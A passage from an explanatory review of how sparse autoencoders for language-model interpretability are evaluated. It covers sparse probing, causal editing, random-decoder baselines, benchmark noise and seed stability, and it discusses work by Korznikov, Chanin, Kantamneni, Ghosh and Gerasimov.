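- *Causal editing* transfers some activations from one input to another. For example, activations from "Tokyo" might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of two parts, success in changing the chosen fact and success in leaving the others alone.

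Sparse probing is this field's version of downstream accuracy. The causal editing score needs careful interpretation because an edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5, by failing the first part completely and passing the second completely.

### Artificial embeddings with known features

Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial embeddings. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each embedding from about 20 of them, with random positive weights. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, so the settings matched the data.

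When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. With BatchTopK, only three features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any entry. TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active entries leaves less room for alternative solutions.

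The 7–9% recovery rate for these three designs comes from a more realistic setting, where the most common features appear in about one embedding in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. TopK did better here too, with 43%, but all four designs found almost only the most common features. They could still explain about 71% of the variance, probably because a dictionary that contains only the most common features can explain much of it. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, according to a calculation from these settings that is not in the paper.

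Features in this test occur independently of each other, which is unrealistic. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, where explained variance looks more informative. With 20 active entries, the four designs rank in the same order by explained variance (TopK 0.897, JumpReLU 0.844, BatchTopK 0.799, Matryoshka 0.773) and by the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its nearest entry (0.644, 0.441, 0.322, 0.309). But autoencoders with similar explained variance can still differ greatly in how well they recover the features. BatchTopK with 100 active entries has an explained variance of 0.891, about the same as TopK with 20, but its average cosine similarity is only 0.489, compared with 0.644 for TopK.

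### Autoencoders that are partly random

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore asked how well an autoencoder scores if part of it cannot learn. They trained three baselines on the same 500 million tokens of web text as the ordinary autoencoders:

- The *frozen decoder* has random concept vectors that never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, which determines when each entry is active.
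- The *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random concept vectors. They can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.
- The *frozen encoder* has random directions for detecting when an entry should be active. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active entries, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

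| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as showing that the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The probing figure belongs to the frozen decoder and the other two to the soft-frozen decoder, so no single baseline comes close on everything. "Match" is also too strong because, across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-entry probing and 20 of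 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of equality.

The frozen-decoder baseline keeps 87% of the trained autoencoder's margin over random guessing in one-entry probing, even though its concept vectors are random, matched to real embeddings only in overall spread. Probing uses only the activations, and the encoder that produces them was still trained. A good probing score is therefore little evidence that the concept vectors are the model's features. Causal editing does depend on the concept vectors, and there the frozen decoder scores 0.554, barely better than an edit that does nothing.

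The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained autoencoder at editing, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its vectors have practically no chance of coming within the permitted distance of an arbitrary feature, but training can still move them much closer to one. A random starting direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a vector made of 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature satisfies the constraint. Its cosine similarity with the feature is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions. With a stricter limit of 0.95, the highest possible similarity falls to about 0.31, but the editing score falls only to 0.681. Editing evidently does not require exact directions, but these results do not show that it works with meaningless ones.

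The frozen encoder is the closest counterpart to the random-concept control for bottleneck models. It keeps 62% of the margin over guessing in one-entry probing, and roughly 30% of its entries score above 0.7 for interpretability. Among tens of thousands of random directions, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

Results on a second model, Llama-3-8B, show why a metric's scale matters. One frozen-decoder autoencoder explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing. Its editing score was 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. The trained autoencoder hardly edited anything either, so the small gap doesn't show that the random vectors worked.

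Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. That seems right, because the baselines show that a dictionary can score well without finding the model's features, but they don't show that trained dictionaries have failed to find any.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Small gaps between scores may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored one autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds and found that two single scores for one-entry probing must differ by about 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller, although Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. A variant of sparse probing with 113 classification tasks instead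 of five lowers the threshold to 0.004.

A metric with low noise can still fail to distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics could tell the variants apart with confidence: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-task probing and the combined score for causal editing. On several of the others, a different variant scored best with each seed.

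Some metrics failed more basic checks. *Spurious correlation removal* measures whether deleting a few entries stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute. On artificial data, a dictionary made of the true features scored lower on it than 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

Sparse probing was a much better indicator of faithfulness on artificial data. Chanin trained the 35 autoencoders, each with 4,096 entries, on embeddings built from 16,384 known features. The rank correlation between probing accuracy and recovery of the true directions was 0.70 when the probe used one entry and 0.76 when it used four. This is the field's best evidence that downstream accuracy can indicate faithfulness to the features.

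The correlation depends on the choice of tasks, which limits how far the result extends to real models. In these tests, the classifier had to detect whether a particular true feature was present. When the tasks used rarer features that the dictionaries had no room for, the correlation fell to 0.01 with one dictionary entry and 0.23 with four. It stayed between 0.48 and 0.87 for logical combinations of the common features, which are perhaps more like ordinary human concepts. Nobody can choose tasks to match a real model's features, because those features are what the autoencoder is supposed to discover.

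Accuracy also stops being informative once it is high. With 16 entries, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Comparison with ordinary classifiers

If dictionary entries correspond to the concepts a model uses, they might make good inputs for a classifier, especially when training data are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on the 113 tasks that Chanin later used, mainly with embeddings from Gemma-2-9B. Their baseline was whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the embedding, did best on validation data. They then added classifiers on 16 or 128 autoencoder entries to the five methods and measured whether choosing from the larger set improved results on new data.

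With plenty of balanced training data, a user would have picked a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Autoencoders gave no average advantage with small or unbalanced training sets either. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did not help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

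This contrasts with the classification experiment of Stein and colleagues, where concept scores beat a classifier on the raw embeddings. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each ordinary method, and a less tuned baseline might have lost. When their autoencoder classifiers could use every token of a text instead of only the last, they won on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% after the ordinary classifiers received a comparable improvement.

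Good accuracy from a single entry can also be misleading. One entry distinguished text by people from text by ChatGPT with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99) but much less well after translation into French (0.64), so "living room" would be the wrong name for what it represents.

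The dictionaries' lack of an advantage is not strong evidence against them because, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a model's true features might help a classifier only slightly. If so, downstream accuracy is a poor test of whether a dictionary has recovered those features, since random concepts can do well and true ones may do no better than the embedding.

Sparse autoencoders have helped with other tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues cite studies that used them to remove bias from a classifier, find undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and stop a language model from writing regular expressions (search patterns for text). They caution that each study covers a single example and that the baselines vary in quality. In their own experiments, one dictionary entry that responded to ungrammatical text did considerably better than logistic regression on sentences that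 a grammar dataset had mislabelled. Such uses need only a few informative entries and don't require the whole dictionary to consist of the model's features.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

If a model has one correct dictionary and training finds it, training again should produce the same entries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. The researchers paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder's concept vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

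The table gives the share of entries that met this standard, in per cent, for two designs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |

With BatchTopK, the autoencoders trained on less data did slightly better than the references at one-entry probing, by 0.022, 0.036 and 0.006 on average, but none of these differences was significant. Their reconstructions also preserved the language model's predictions almost as well. Two dictionaries can therefore have about the same downstream accuracy even when they share only one entry in fifty. In one moderately similar pair, one entry responded to words about cancer and medical research and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

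These runs differed in the amount of data, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report how well two references with different random starting values would agree. Two of the three matched pairs they describe in detail have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. Runs with different starting values might share even fewer entries.

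Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries each on the same embeddings from GPT-2, an older language model. Only the starting values differed between runs. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, entries reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

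Agreement across seeds depends heavily on the setting. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often less than half of the dictionary entries persist across seeds. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 between matched entries.

The unstable entries in GPT-2 were less important than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, but deleting the unstable entries still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. About 8% of entries were still unstable even after ten billion tokens of training.

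Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable entries collapsed, but automated interpretability scores could still be high. The drop in stability supports the defenders' case because it shows that an autoencoder finds something in a trained model that is absent from a random one.

Stable entries can still be wrong, since a method can make the same mistake every time. TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable on GPT-2, but on the artificial embeddings with equally common features, TopK recovered nearly all the features and BatchTopK almost none. The data were different, but these results would be surprising if stability were a good measure of recovery. The ReLU autoencoder was the most stable design on GPT-2, with 81% of entries stable and almost none unstable, but it explained less of the variance than TopK (0.833 compared with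 0.892, at similar sparsity).

### Whether a unique set of features exists

Training may also produce different dictionaries because several are equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, the subspaces they spanned were much the same from run to run. To see how this could happen, they built artificial embeddings in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders reliably found the 80 features outside the plane, but entries for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

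A colour wheel shows why a plane causes this trouble. Suppose a model represents hue as an angle in a plane, and all hues are equally common. Three concept vectors 120 degrees apart can rebuild any hue with at most two of them active. They could point to red, green and blue, or to yellow, cyan and magenta. Both sets have sensible names and, by symmetry, the same reconstruction error and sparsity. One-entry probing would score the first set higher if the task were to recognise red, and the second higher if it were to recognise yellow. But neither set is more faithful to the model, because the model uses the whole plane to represent hue.

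Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Bhalla and others that makes this argument for multidimensional concepts in general. It challenges the assumption, shared by all the designs above, that each feature is a single direction. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries from smaller and larger samples converge as the data grow, but their theorem assumes that all the best dictionaries contain the same features, which is the point in dispute.

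Non-uniqueness does not explain every failure, however. The artificial test with equally common features had a correct set of 3,200 directions, and TopK found nearly all of them, but three other designs did not. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable entry in a real model comes from an ambiguous subspace.

When the ambiguity is real, a claim about a subspace can be true of the model even though a claim about any single vector in it is arbitrary. This also affects CCE, which finds a subspace for each attribute and then uses cluster centres as the concept vectors. The clusters can pick out particular directions if the attribute has separate values, like the three colours in CLEVR, but if it varies continuously, like hue, CCE could find the right plane and still return a different set of colours on each run.
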